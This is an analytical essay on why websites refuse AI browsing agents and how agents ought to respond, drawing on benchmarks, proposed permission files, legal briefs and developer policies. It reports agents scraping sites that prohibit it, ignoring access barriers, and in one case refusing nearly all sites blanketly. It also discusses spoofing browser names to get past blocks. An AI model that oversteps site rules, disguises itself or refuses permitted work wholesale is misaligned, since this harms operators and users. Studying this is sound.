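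A stated reason can also matter even when nobody can check it. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic accepts that unverified claims by users and by businesses that deploy Claude can make one interpretation of a request more likely, and that someone who gives false context is partly responsible for the outcome. That discussion doesn't cover claims by websites, but by analogy, an agent that stays out because of a false fraud warning has behaved reasonably, and the website's operator bears much of the blame for the gap in the traveller's comparison. Anthropic also asks for more caution about claims that would unlock a behaviour than about requests for restraint. An agent can therefore accept "please stay out of customer accounts" on weaker evidence than "agents may log in here".

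The most serious weakness is that an agent trying to finish its task will tend to favour whichever reason is easiest to dismiss, which for a price comparison is usually competition. It can do this without ignoring any evidence. If it starts with a prior of 0.50 for competition instead of 0.20 and shrinks the other priors in proportion, competition becomes the most probable reason at 39%, and every step of the arithmetic would look correct. The agent's maker could reduce this risk by fixing the priors before a traveller is waiting for an answer.

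### Why an agent should not test the block

The agent could get better evidence of the reason by repeating the refused request more slowly, then under another name, then from another network, and seeing which change got it in. But such probing is objectionable in itself.

If the fourth site serves its room listings when the agent calls itself Firefox, the agent has obtained the page under a false name, even if it only wanted to learn why it had been refused. The site's staff could also mistake the requests for an attack, which may give the operator a new reason to keep the rule.

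Probing also adds load. If a thousand travellers' agents each tried 18 variations of a request for one page, the site would receive 18,000 requests instead of 1,000. The HTTP standard discourages at least the simplest form of probing. In the version quoted in WebFX's *What Is a 403 Status Code?*, software should not automatically repeat a forbidden request with the same credentials, though it may try again with different ones. That exception fits a traveller who supplies a login, but hardly an agent that borrows a browser's name, since the name proves nothing about the visitor.

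Researchers send test requests under several names, and Chen, Chen and Karray's survey of refusals depended on this. But researchers test for a limited time and publish their findings, so nobody else has to repeat the tests. An agent on an errand would be testing the block for one person's benefit and would have a strong interest in getting past it. It can instead use published research, read any explanation that came with the refusal, or suggest that the traveller ask the operator.

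### What agents do when a site says no

*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), a benchmark of legal compliance, tested whether six AI models respect prohibitions on scraping, the automated collection of a website's content. It covered 1,895 popular websites, of which 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or robots.txt and 269 did not. On 1,024 of the 1,626, the prohibition appeared only in the terms, so an agent that reads only robots.txt would miss 63% of the prohibitions.

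Each model had a tool for fetching pages and an instruction to scrape a site's landing page. The researchers tested eight versions of the instruction, from the bare request to one that included both documents in full and a warning that the agent was legally required to comply. The table shows how often the models did not scrape sites that prohibited it under four of the eight prompts. In a parallel experiment, 180 people each decided whether to press a "scrape" button for 15 sites.

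| | Bare request | With links to the rules | With a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near zero | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near zero | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near zero | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near zero | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
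| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Given a bare request, which is closest to what an ordinary user would type, five of the six models scraped nearly every site that prohibited scraping. People declined to scrape those sites about half the time, but they were not much better at telling which sites prohibited it, since they also declined to scrape 38.9% of the sites that had no prohibition.

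When told to ignore the terms, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited it, but also 98.5% of the sites that prohibited nothing. Imperial and colleagues read its answers and found blanket refusals, possibly triggered by the wording of the instruction. Claude distinguished between the two groups far better when the researchers simply pasted both documents into the prompt. In that case, it did not scrape 83.6% of the prohibiting sites and only 8.2% of the others.

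Looking up the rules did not make the models follow them. Given links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it complied on only 14.2% of the sites that prohibited scraping. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations, in 535 of which the agent had given a reason for going ahead. In about 70% of those 535, it had found nothing against scraping in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. They attribute this mainly to poor legal interpretation, but it would also fit an agent that stops looking once it finds a document that doesn't prohibit scraping.

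The benchmark's score depends only on whether the agent fetched a page and whether the site prohibited scraping, so an agent could score perfectly without knowing why any site objected. The labels also don't distinguish crawlers from user-directed agents. A robots.txt file that barred only ClaudeBot counted as a prohibition for all six models, though this affects few results because only 101 sites got their label from robots.txt alone. The models date from early 2026 or before, and several of their makers have since released stronger ones.

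Two other benchmarks come somewhat closer to testing whether agents can infer why a site refuses them. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 855 tasks built around barriers such as dead links, login walls and rate limits. Average success fell from 89.4% without a barrier to 43.7% with one. When no legitimate alternative existed, the agent had to identify the barrier correctly and say that it had no answer. Agents often retried without success or broke the site's access rules, and they rarely asked the user for help even when only the user could unblock the page.

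The benchmark covers the barrier but not the operator's motive, which is harder to recognise than a rate limit. For example, it counts an archived copy as a legitimate substitute for a blocked page. An operator worried about server load would agree, because reading the copy puts no load on the site, but one worried about advertising might not, because the reader still never visits the site.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models consider the merits of a rule. They had an AI model write 1,290 requests for help in evading rules, most of which were plainly unjust, absurd or unfairly applied. Across 18 model configurations, the models discussed what was wrong with the flawed rules in 57.5% of cases but declined to help in 75.4%. They helped people evade sound rules only 4.2% of the time, so the quality of the rule made some difference. But a model that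 recognizes a rule's flaws may act just like one that doesn't, so an observer can't infer from an agent's compliance that it understood the reason for the rule.

The invented requests described people facing landlords, employers and governments, and the researchers kept only cases where the injustice was obvious. An unexplained 403 from a booking site is much harder to judge. The 57.5% may also be too high, because human reviewers found that the AI grader credited this kind of discussion too generously.

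### Files that state conditions

Agents would have less to guess if sites published their conditions. Bandara and colleagues propose agents.txt partly so that agents no longer have to interpret failed requests. The permission manifest that Marro and colleagues propose, agent-permissions.json, is more detailed. Each rule names an action, the part of the page it applies to, whether the site allows it and any limits. The fourth booking site could permit ten room searches an hour and require a person to approve any payment:

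```
{ "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#room-search", "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
      { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 } } }

{ "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#pay", "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
```

The software that controls the agent's browser can check these rules before each click, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. The manifest also has guidelines in ordinary language for conduct that no single button controls, such as booking rooms in bulk, and the model must interpret these. Marro and colleagues warn that a site could hide malicious instructions in the guidelines. They expect the format to suit shops, booking sites and archives better than sites that depend on advertising.

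Chowdhury's terms.txt is better suited to those sites, because it can set prices. The file lists the terms for each part of a site and each purpose, such as search, training or acting for a person:

```
Path: /rooms/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: search     allow
Purpose: agent      charge 0.003 USD/request
Purpose: train-ai   deny
```

An exchange between the agent and the site then puts the terms into effect.

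1. The agent reads the file and finds the terms for its purpose.
2. It sends a signed request that declares the purpose and includes payment if the terms require it. It can add a token showing that it acts for a subscriber, without revealing which one.
3. The site's server checks the signature, the purpose and the payment against the terms.
4. The server returns the page with a signed receipt, or a status code: 401 if the identity check fails, 402 with a price, or 403 if the terms exclude the visit.

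The checks are fast, taking 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request in Chowdhury's prototype. They also let a refused agent distinguish a problem with its identity from a demand for money. But the signature proves only who declared the purpose. If a company signs "search" and then trains a model on the page, the site can trace the lie to the company but could not have prevented it.

Neither format has a field for the operator's reason, but the permissions and conditions they convey are often sufficient. An agent that sees a limit of ten searches an hour can answer the counterfactual question because it knows that a slower visitor is welcome, whether the operator set the limit to protect its servers or for another reason.

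The reason still matters when a rule has no conditions or doesn't cover the agent's situation. Suppose the manifest forbids agents to press the button that holds a room for an hour. If the operator wants to keep rooms free for other guests, the agent shouldn't get the same hold by writing to the hotel's chat assistant. If the operator only wants to avoid triggering a query that uses a lot of server resources, writing to the assistant may be harmless. The manifest would contain the same line in both cases. An operator could explain the rule in the manifest's plain-language guidelines, but the format doesn't require an explanation.

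Error messages have moved in the same direction. In March 2026 Cloudflare began sending machine-readable refusals, sorted into ten categories, to agents that request them. The rate-limit category includes a waiting time. The access-denied category includes an instruction not to retry, but it covers every intentional block, whether by network address, country or firewall rule, so a fraud filter and a ban on a competitor would both produce it. In April Cloudflare (2026) extended the format to ten kinds of server error, with a category that indicates where the fault lies, so an agent can at least distinguish a refusal from a server failure.

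Sites will not necessarily get more compliance by writing more detailed terms. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite research showing that automated visitors obey stricter robots.txt rules less often than lenient ones. The formats for these terms depend on agents' makers building the checks into their software, so that ignoring a site's terms takes a deliberate decision.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* would require operators of online platforms to disclose what they block "and on what grounds". An operator could still give a respectable reason and hide the real one, but outsiders could compare the published reason with how the site treats its own agent and its partners' agents. The same paper argues that hiding a block from customers may already count as deception under American consumer law. If so, publishing a false reason would presumably carry some legal risk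 too, which would make stated reasons somewhat better evidence than they are today.

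## Which reasons deserve an agent's deference

The traveller's agent can make a fair guess at why the fourth site refused it, but people disagree about whether the reason should affect what it does next. On the owner view, an operator's refusal is final whatever the reason, like a homeowner's. On the tool view, an agent is its user's tool and owes the site only what the user owes. On the reasons view, the agent should defer to some reasons but not others.

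### The owner view

A host can ask a guest to leave without explaining why, and the guest has to go even if the reason seems silly, because it is the host's house. On this view, a website's operator likewise decides who may use its servers and pages, because the operator pays for them.

Amazon comes close to this when it says that shopping agents such as Perplexity's Comet should respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon also complained about the quality of shopping through Comet but did not make the obligation depend on that complaint. Its statement covers agents that buy and does not address what obligations read-only fetchers have.

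Such a refusal is meant to provide what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a content-independent reason. If a friend warns that the ice on a pond is thin, the reason to stay off is the thin ice, and it disappears if the friend is wrong. If the park keeper orders everybody off, the order is supposed to be a reason in itself. Orders from the keeper to stay off the grass or leave by the north gate would be meant as reasons too, though the orders have nothing in common except who gave them. In a 1982 essay on commands, Hart added that someone who gives an order also intends to stop the hearer from deliberating about whether to follow it.

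Joseph Raz had analysed that second feature in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Ordinary reasons count for or against an action, while an exclusionary reason, as Raz called it, is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Ann is tired after a long day when a friend offers her a complicated investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She refuses because she doesn't trust her judgement that evening, not because she thinks the investment is bad. Her tiredness is a reason to leave the investment's merits out of her decision, but it isn't evidence against the investment.

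If an operator's refusal works in the same way, the agent should disregard the forty euros the traveller might save, rather than weigh them against the operator's wishes. But exclusionary reasons can be limited in scope. A refusal might rule out acting for money or convenience but not acting to save a life, so an agent could still read a poison helpline's number on a page that bars agents.

The owner view is easy to apply, and operators can rely on it. It also lets them keep their reasons private, which matters for security because explaining fraud rules would tell thieves what to avoid.

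Hart and Raz explain what an authoritative refusal would be like, but they don't show that a website's operator has that authority. Raz's test for authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is whether people follow the reasons they already have better by obeying the authority than by judging for themselves. An operator passes this test when it refuses visits to limit server load, because it can see all the traffic and the agent can't. It fails when it only wants to keep a rival out, because the agent's user never had a reason to protect the site from rivals.

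A defender of the owner view therefore has to rely on property rights more than on expertise. Those rights are a weaker basis for turning visitors away from a business open to the public than from a home. Many countries forbid shops to refuse people because of their race, and a shop that bars dogs usually has to admit a guide dog. The owner view is also hard to apply when an intermediary switched on the block by default, because it isn't clear that the owner has refused anybody.

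### The tool view

Two groups of civil liberties organisations argued for a version of the tool view when they supported Perplexity in court. In the brief by McSherry and colleagues, EFF objected to giving companies "veto power" over how people use public web pages. EFF started from the premise, which the court later adopted, that Comet's user is the one visiting Amazon. If a company could forbid a tool like Comet, EFF argued, it could also forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use. In 2020 Facebook invoked hacking laws to threaten the developers of the Friendly Social Browser, because their browser changed how Facebook appeared to the people using it.

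The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed the other brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They describe Comet as working "at the users' behest and with their consent" to reach information those users are already allowed to see. They add that automated research tools mostly do what a person could do by hand, and they quote a federal court that compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes.

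Both briefs are about hacking law. Whether a visit is a crime is a much narrower question than whether an agent should make it, so someone could agree entirely with both briefs and still think an agent should stay away when asked.

The tool view still limits what an agent may do. The traveller may not crash a server or evade a ticket limit, so the agent may not either, and the traveller can't waive other people's interests. Under this view, the agent is also bound by the traveller's promises. Anyone with an eBay account, for example, has accepted a user agreement that forbids shopping agents without eBay's permission, so their agent is bound by it too. The tool view gives an agent the most freedom on public pages, where the user has agreed to nothing.

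People can't always delegate what they are allowed to do themselves. A man can send his neighbour to collect a parcel, but he can't send her to the gym on his membership or have her sit his driving test. The gym sold access to one person, and the test is pointless unless he takes it himself. A magazine funded by adverts can argue that permission to read its pages, like a gym membership, covers only the person who was given it. The principle that an agent owes a website only what its user owes doesn't settle this, because the magazine and the user disagree about whether permission to read includes permission to send software.

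### The reasons view

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* comes close to the reasons view, since it proposes judging a restriction by its purpose and by whether a milder one would do. Its proposals are addressed to platforms and their regulators, so having an agent apply such a test during a task goes a step further. Law professor Eric Goldman's worry that operators will overclaim their right to exclude visitors also points toward the reasons view.

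An agent that takes this view needs criteria, and five seem to matter most.

1. **Is the interest legitimate?** Protecting customers' accounts is. Hiding a fraud from them isn't.
2. **How large is the harm?** It may be a fraction of a cent or an emptied account.
3. **Does this visit cause it?** The agent should count its visit together with all the similar visits that other copies of it will make.
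4. **Could the agent remove the harm and still do the task?** Slowing down or paying may be enough.
5. **Who bears the cost of a mistake?** An agent should be more careful with other people's losses than with its user's.

The second and third criteria can be combined in a rough calculation. Going on does more good than harm if

```
benefit to the user > chance that the reason applies × harm if it does
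```

If the traveller can open the fourth site by hand, the agent's visit saves only about two minutes, worth perhaps 50 cents, not forty euros. With a 40% chance that the operator's reason applies, continuing is worthwhile only if the harm would be below €1.25. If the harm would be a stolen account worth €200, continuing is worthwhile only if that chance is below 0.25%.

The calculation also shows why comparing costs and benefits isn't enough. An agent's visit lost the travel magazine about six cents of advertising income but saved the traveller time worth 50 cents, so by this measure the agent should always go on. But the magazine bears the loss and never agreed to it. Since the traveller could pay the six cents and still be better off, the time saved is a better argument for paying the magazine than for using its site without paying.

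The first table applies the criteria to an ordinary errand like the hotel search.

| Interest | Legitimate? | Size of the harm | Does this visit cause it? | Can the agent remove it? | Who bears a mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server load | Yes | Usually tiny, but it adds up | A small part of it | Mostly, by making fewer and slower requests | The operator and other visitors |
| Security and fraud | Yes | Possibly very large | Rarely | Partly, by proving its identity and leaving log-ins to the user | Account holders and the operator |
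| Other users | Yes | From a lost seat to a flooded forum | Only if it buys, reserves or posts | Yes, if reading is enough | People who never agreed to the risk |
| Advertising | Yes | A few cents | Yes, if it replaces a human visit | Yes, by paying or sending the user | The operator |
| Competition | Often | Up to a lost sale | Yes, by comparing prices well | No | The operator if the agent goes on, the user and rivals if it stays out |

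The second gives a verdict for each interest and the objection that seems hardest to answer.

| Interest | Verdict | Strongest objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server load | Defer to any request to wait or slow down. A blanket ban has a weaker claim on a light visit. | Every light visitor thinks it is the exception, and only the operator sees the total. |
| Security and fraud | Defer completely on log-in, account and payment pages, and by default elsewhere. | Operators can easily claim a security reason, and outsiders can hardly ever check it. |
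| Other users | Defer on anything that takes a place or speaks to people. Reading seldom needs it. | The operator may be protecting itself in its users' name. |
| Advertising | Defer unless the agent can pay or bring the user to the page. | Nobody owes adverts their attention, and people with ad blockers read the same page free. |
| Competition | The motive alone deserves little deference, but it doesn't excuse deception. | Small firms need the freedom to choose their partners, and an agent can't judge a market. |

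### Whether a lost sale counts as harm

An agent that books with a cheaper rival leaves the first site worse off. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who lose out in a competitive examination or a crowded profession have no moral or legal right to be spared that loss, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. By Mill's standard, the agent doesn't wrong the first site by finding a better price elsewhere, but it might if it lied to gain access to the site.

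Customers may pay a lot more when operators can prevent comparison. EFF cites a legal scholar's estimate that hindering fare-comparison services let airlines raise some fares by more than 20%, costing travellers $7.3 billion a year. EFF was arguing for one side of a lawsuit, but even a tenth of that estimate would be a large sum. EFF also notes that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant at the time, gave information only about products sold on Amazon, so shoppers couldn't use it to compare Amazon with other shops.

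But operators are also free to choose their partners. A small hotel chain that refuses a giant's agent is exercising the same freedom as Amazon, with far less power to harm anybody. To tell the two cases apart, an agent would have to judge the market within a few seconds, from a 403 error alone. The European Commission has investigators and can demand documents, and it still took almost eight months from Meta's ban on rival chatbots to reach a provisional order.

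An operator's wish to suppress price comparison doesn't deserve an agent's deference, but this conclusion has limited practical effect. If a server has refused an agent that gave its real name, the agent can usually get in only by giving a false one, which is deceptive whatever the operator's motive. The conclusion matters for robots.txt and terms of service, because an agent can openly ignore those and often still receive the page. An agent confident that a site was using them to suppress price comparison could then read the page under its own name, and the operator could still block it.

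### The case for complying by default

That confidence is the weak point of the reasons view, because an agent trying to finish its task tends to favour whichever reason is easiest to dismiss. Like Ann at the end of her day, the agent can't trust its judgement of the merits. This gives it an exclusionary reason of its own, even if the operator has no authority over it.

Whether this settles the matter depends on how often the agent errs and how much its errors cost. Suppose websites refuse an agent on a million errands, and the operator's reason applies to 300,000 of them. In the other 700,000, continuing would harm nobody and save the user 50 cents' worth of time per errand. Suppose also that an agent that judges for itself needlessly stops in 10% of these harmless cases. All of these figures are invented. The table shows the total cost to everyone.

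| Policy | Harm of €2 per wrongful visit | Harm of €20 per wrongful visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always comply | €350,000 | €350,000 |
| Judge, and wrongly go on in 20% of justified refusals | €155,000 | €1,235,000 |
| Judge, and wrongly go on in 60% of justified refusals | €395,000 | €3,635,000 |

If each wrongful visit costs €2, judging each refusal is better than always complying as long as the agent ignores fewer than 52.5% of justified refusals. At €20, that share must stay below 5.25%. Current evidence gives little confidence that agents would meet either limit, since even the most compliant model in Imperial and colleagues' tests scraped more than half of the sites that prohibited scraping when given links to the rules. Nobody knows how many of those prohibitions were justified, so the comparison is rough.

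Errors do more harm when many copies of an agent share them. If 1,000 people each independently have a 40% chance of misjudging a rule, about 400 of them will ignore it, and the number will almost never exceed 500. If 1,000 copies of one agent all reason alike, there is a 40% chance that all of them ignore it and a 60% chance that none do. The average is still 400, but a small site that could handle 500 extra visitors would almost always cope with the people, and would fail 40% of the time with the agents. However, the agent's maker can correct the mistake in all 1,000 copies at once, which nobody can do for 1,000 people.

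The objection to blanket compliance is that it lets any website operator decide what people may delegate. This matters little while most people browse by hand. But if they come to do most of their shopping, banking and form-filling through agents, an operator could use one line in a text file to make them spend an evening comparing two insurance policies themselves. Blanket compliance would also restrict only honest agents, since the others ignore the rules anyway.

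Some automated visits that operators would like to refuse are useful to the public. EFF describes how journalists at ProPublica used software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's rankings hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Few operators would have agreed to either study. The investigators could publicly defend going ahead without the operator's agreement, while an agent looking for a hotel room could not, but neither study would have happened if all software obeyed every refusal.

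A default that varies with the stakes can satisfy both arguments. On pages where people log in or pay, the harm is large enough that an agent should comply without judging the rule for itself. On public pages the harm is usually small, and an agent's judgement could in principle work better than automatic compliance, though probably not until tests show that its errors are rare. The agent's maker could make some of these judgements in advance, by deciding for whole classes of page and publishing the decisions, so that the model doesn't have to assess those rules while a user waits.

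### Complying and telling the user

An agent can also comply, tell its user what it was refused and the likely reason, and then offer a permitted route or leave the visit to the user. In the hotel case, the agent might write: "The fourth site refused automated visitors and gave no reason. It sells access to registered agents, so its operator may be worried about fraud or lost income. This link opens its search page with your dates filled in."

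A wrong guess about a site's motive does much less damage when the agent only reports it than when the agent acts on it. The traveller might think slightly worse of a site that deserved better, but the agent hasn't overloaded its servers or taken its pages. The agent should still give its evidence along with its conclusion, because wrongly telling a million customers "this shop is hiding its prices" could do real harm.

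Telling users which sites refused the agent also puts some pressure on operators. If the agent silently leaves those sites out, users don't learn that the comparison was incomplete. Users who know a site is missing can complain, check it by hand or shop elsewhere, and an operator that hears from enough of them may reconsider.

Any alternative the agent uses must also respect the likely reason for the refusal. If the site has an API or sells registered access, the agent can suggest it, and the hotel's own website may list the same room. The agent shouldn't send a second agent to fetch the page, since the rule excludes software, but the traveller can visit it. If the traveller then copies the room's details into the conversation, the agent can include them in the comparison. The site has had a human visitor, which meets the operator's concerns about fraud and advertising, though perhaps not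 a wish to avoid being compared.

This deference has drawbacks. At the refusal rate Chen, Chen and Karray measured, an unverified agent checking ten travel sites would leave about four for the traveller to check, which would take roughly eight minutes. Handing sites back is no use to somebody who wants an agent to watch prices overnight. A user may also reply "try anyway", which shows how much the errand matters to them but doesn't change the operator's interest.

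Telling users to open the link themselves fails most clearly for people who can't use the page by hand. A blind traveller may find that a booking site works badly with a screen reader but well through an agent. A rule against agents then excludes the person along with the software. In this case, the agent is more like a guide dog. These users have the strongest claim to be let in with an agent, and operators would do well to provide for it. However, the agent usually can't prove that it is working for a disabled person, and if operators took its word, every agent would have a reason to claim it.

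### What developers tell their agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have opposite policies on whether robots.txt applies when a user asks for a page. Anthropic lets site operators use the file to block Claude-User, and asks them not to block its IP addresses instead, since a blocked agent might not be able to read the file. OpenAI exempts ChatGPT-User from robots.txt on the grounds that a person started the visit.

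The fetchers behave accordingly. Chen and colleagues found that 99.9% of Claude-User's page requests came within an hour of a request for robots.txt, while ChatGPT-User never requested the file. As far as they could tell, neither did xAI's fetcher, and xAI's documentation doesn't say whether it obeys robots.txt. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports figures for early 2026 from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, showing that ChatGPT-User was disallowed by more sites than any other fetcher and also reached disallowed pages on the most sites.

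Neither policy depends on the operator's reason for refusing. Claude-User stays out whether the two-line robots.txt file protects an overloaded server or a comfortable profit margin, as the owner view requires. ChatGPT-User may proceed in both cases, which fits the tool view. In OpenAI's defence, ChatGPT-User identifies itself truthfully, so an operator who objects can still block it, though the operator of a small site may not know how.

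Both companies also publish general guidance for their models. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should follow instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and their users. A website's operator is none of these. Claude should treat instructions it finds in a web page "as information rather than as commands that must be heeded", but still use good judgement about the interests of third parties. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. A no-agents rule would then be evidence of what the operator wants, which Claude should consider but need not obey.

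Anthropic does ask about reasons when the instruction comes from a business that deploys Claude. Claude should generally follow an odd restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the business doesn't state it. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, a new employee would assume that the airline doesn't want to appear to predict delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it. This is the reasons view with a generous presumption in favour of complying, and it would suit websites quite well, though Anthropic doesn't extend it to them. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming that refusing does no harm, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

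OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values that include minimising harm and acting with care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the people an action affects and following relevant social and professional norms. Obeying robots.txt is arguably such a norm, but OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether it applies to visits that a user requested.

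Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports two smaller changes that also bear on refusals. OpenAI added a note that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, which would seem to rule out sending a second agent after a site refuses the first. OpenAI also now lets users override the principle about controlling side effects. That is a little worrying for website operators, since a user in a hurry has little reason to care what happens to a stranger's server.

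OpenAI's guidance on text from websites has mainly concerned attacks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives malicious instructions hidden in a website as an example of how a model can go wrong. The 2024 version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, has the model treat instructions in tool outputs as information, much as Anthropic does. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the 2025 version more bluntly, as ignoring untrusted data by default. An agent is plainly right to ignore a hidden command to email somebody's password, but it is less clearly right to ignore a posted request that agents leave, although both reach the model as text from a stranger. A workable distinction is that following the command would mean doing something for the stranger, while following the request would only mean stopping.

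None of this guidance distinguishes between an operator's refusals by reason. A model that applied the general values would probably treat a rule against fraud differently from a rule that blocks a competitor, but it would have to infer that distinction.

### The hotel search under each view

On the owner view, the agent stops at the 403 and tells the traveller that the comparison covers three sites. It would do the same if the fourth site had served the page but barred the agent in robots.txt. The operator's reason doesn't change what the agent should do, so the agent doesn't need to guess it.

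On the tool view, the traveller may look at the rooms, so the agent may look on the traveller's behalf. It could open the site in the browser on the traveller's laptop, where the browser's name is accurate and the traveller is present. It would hold no rooms while comparing, because the traveller shouldn't either. This approach gets the fourth price with the least effort, but it gives the operator no say, even if the operator set up the 403 because thieves had been using software just like the agent.

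On the reasons view, the agent starts by estimating that advertising and security are the most likely reasons for the refusal. If it hasn't yet proved its identity, it can repeat the request once with a signature, which changes the request without disguising the agent. If that fails, it can ask whether the traveller wants to pay for registered access. Otherwise it stops, because it can't remove either harm on its own. If it had been almost certain that the site was only avoiding comparison, it could have disregarded a line in robots.txt, but not the 403.

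Under both the owner view and the reasons view, the agent therefore leaves the fourth site to the traveller, who opens the link, finds the room for forty euros less and books it by hand.
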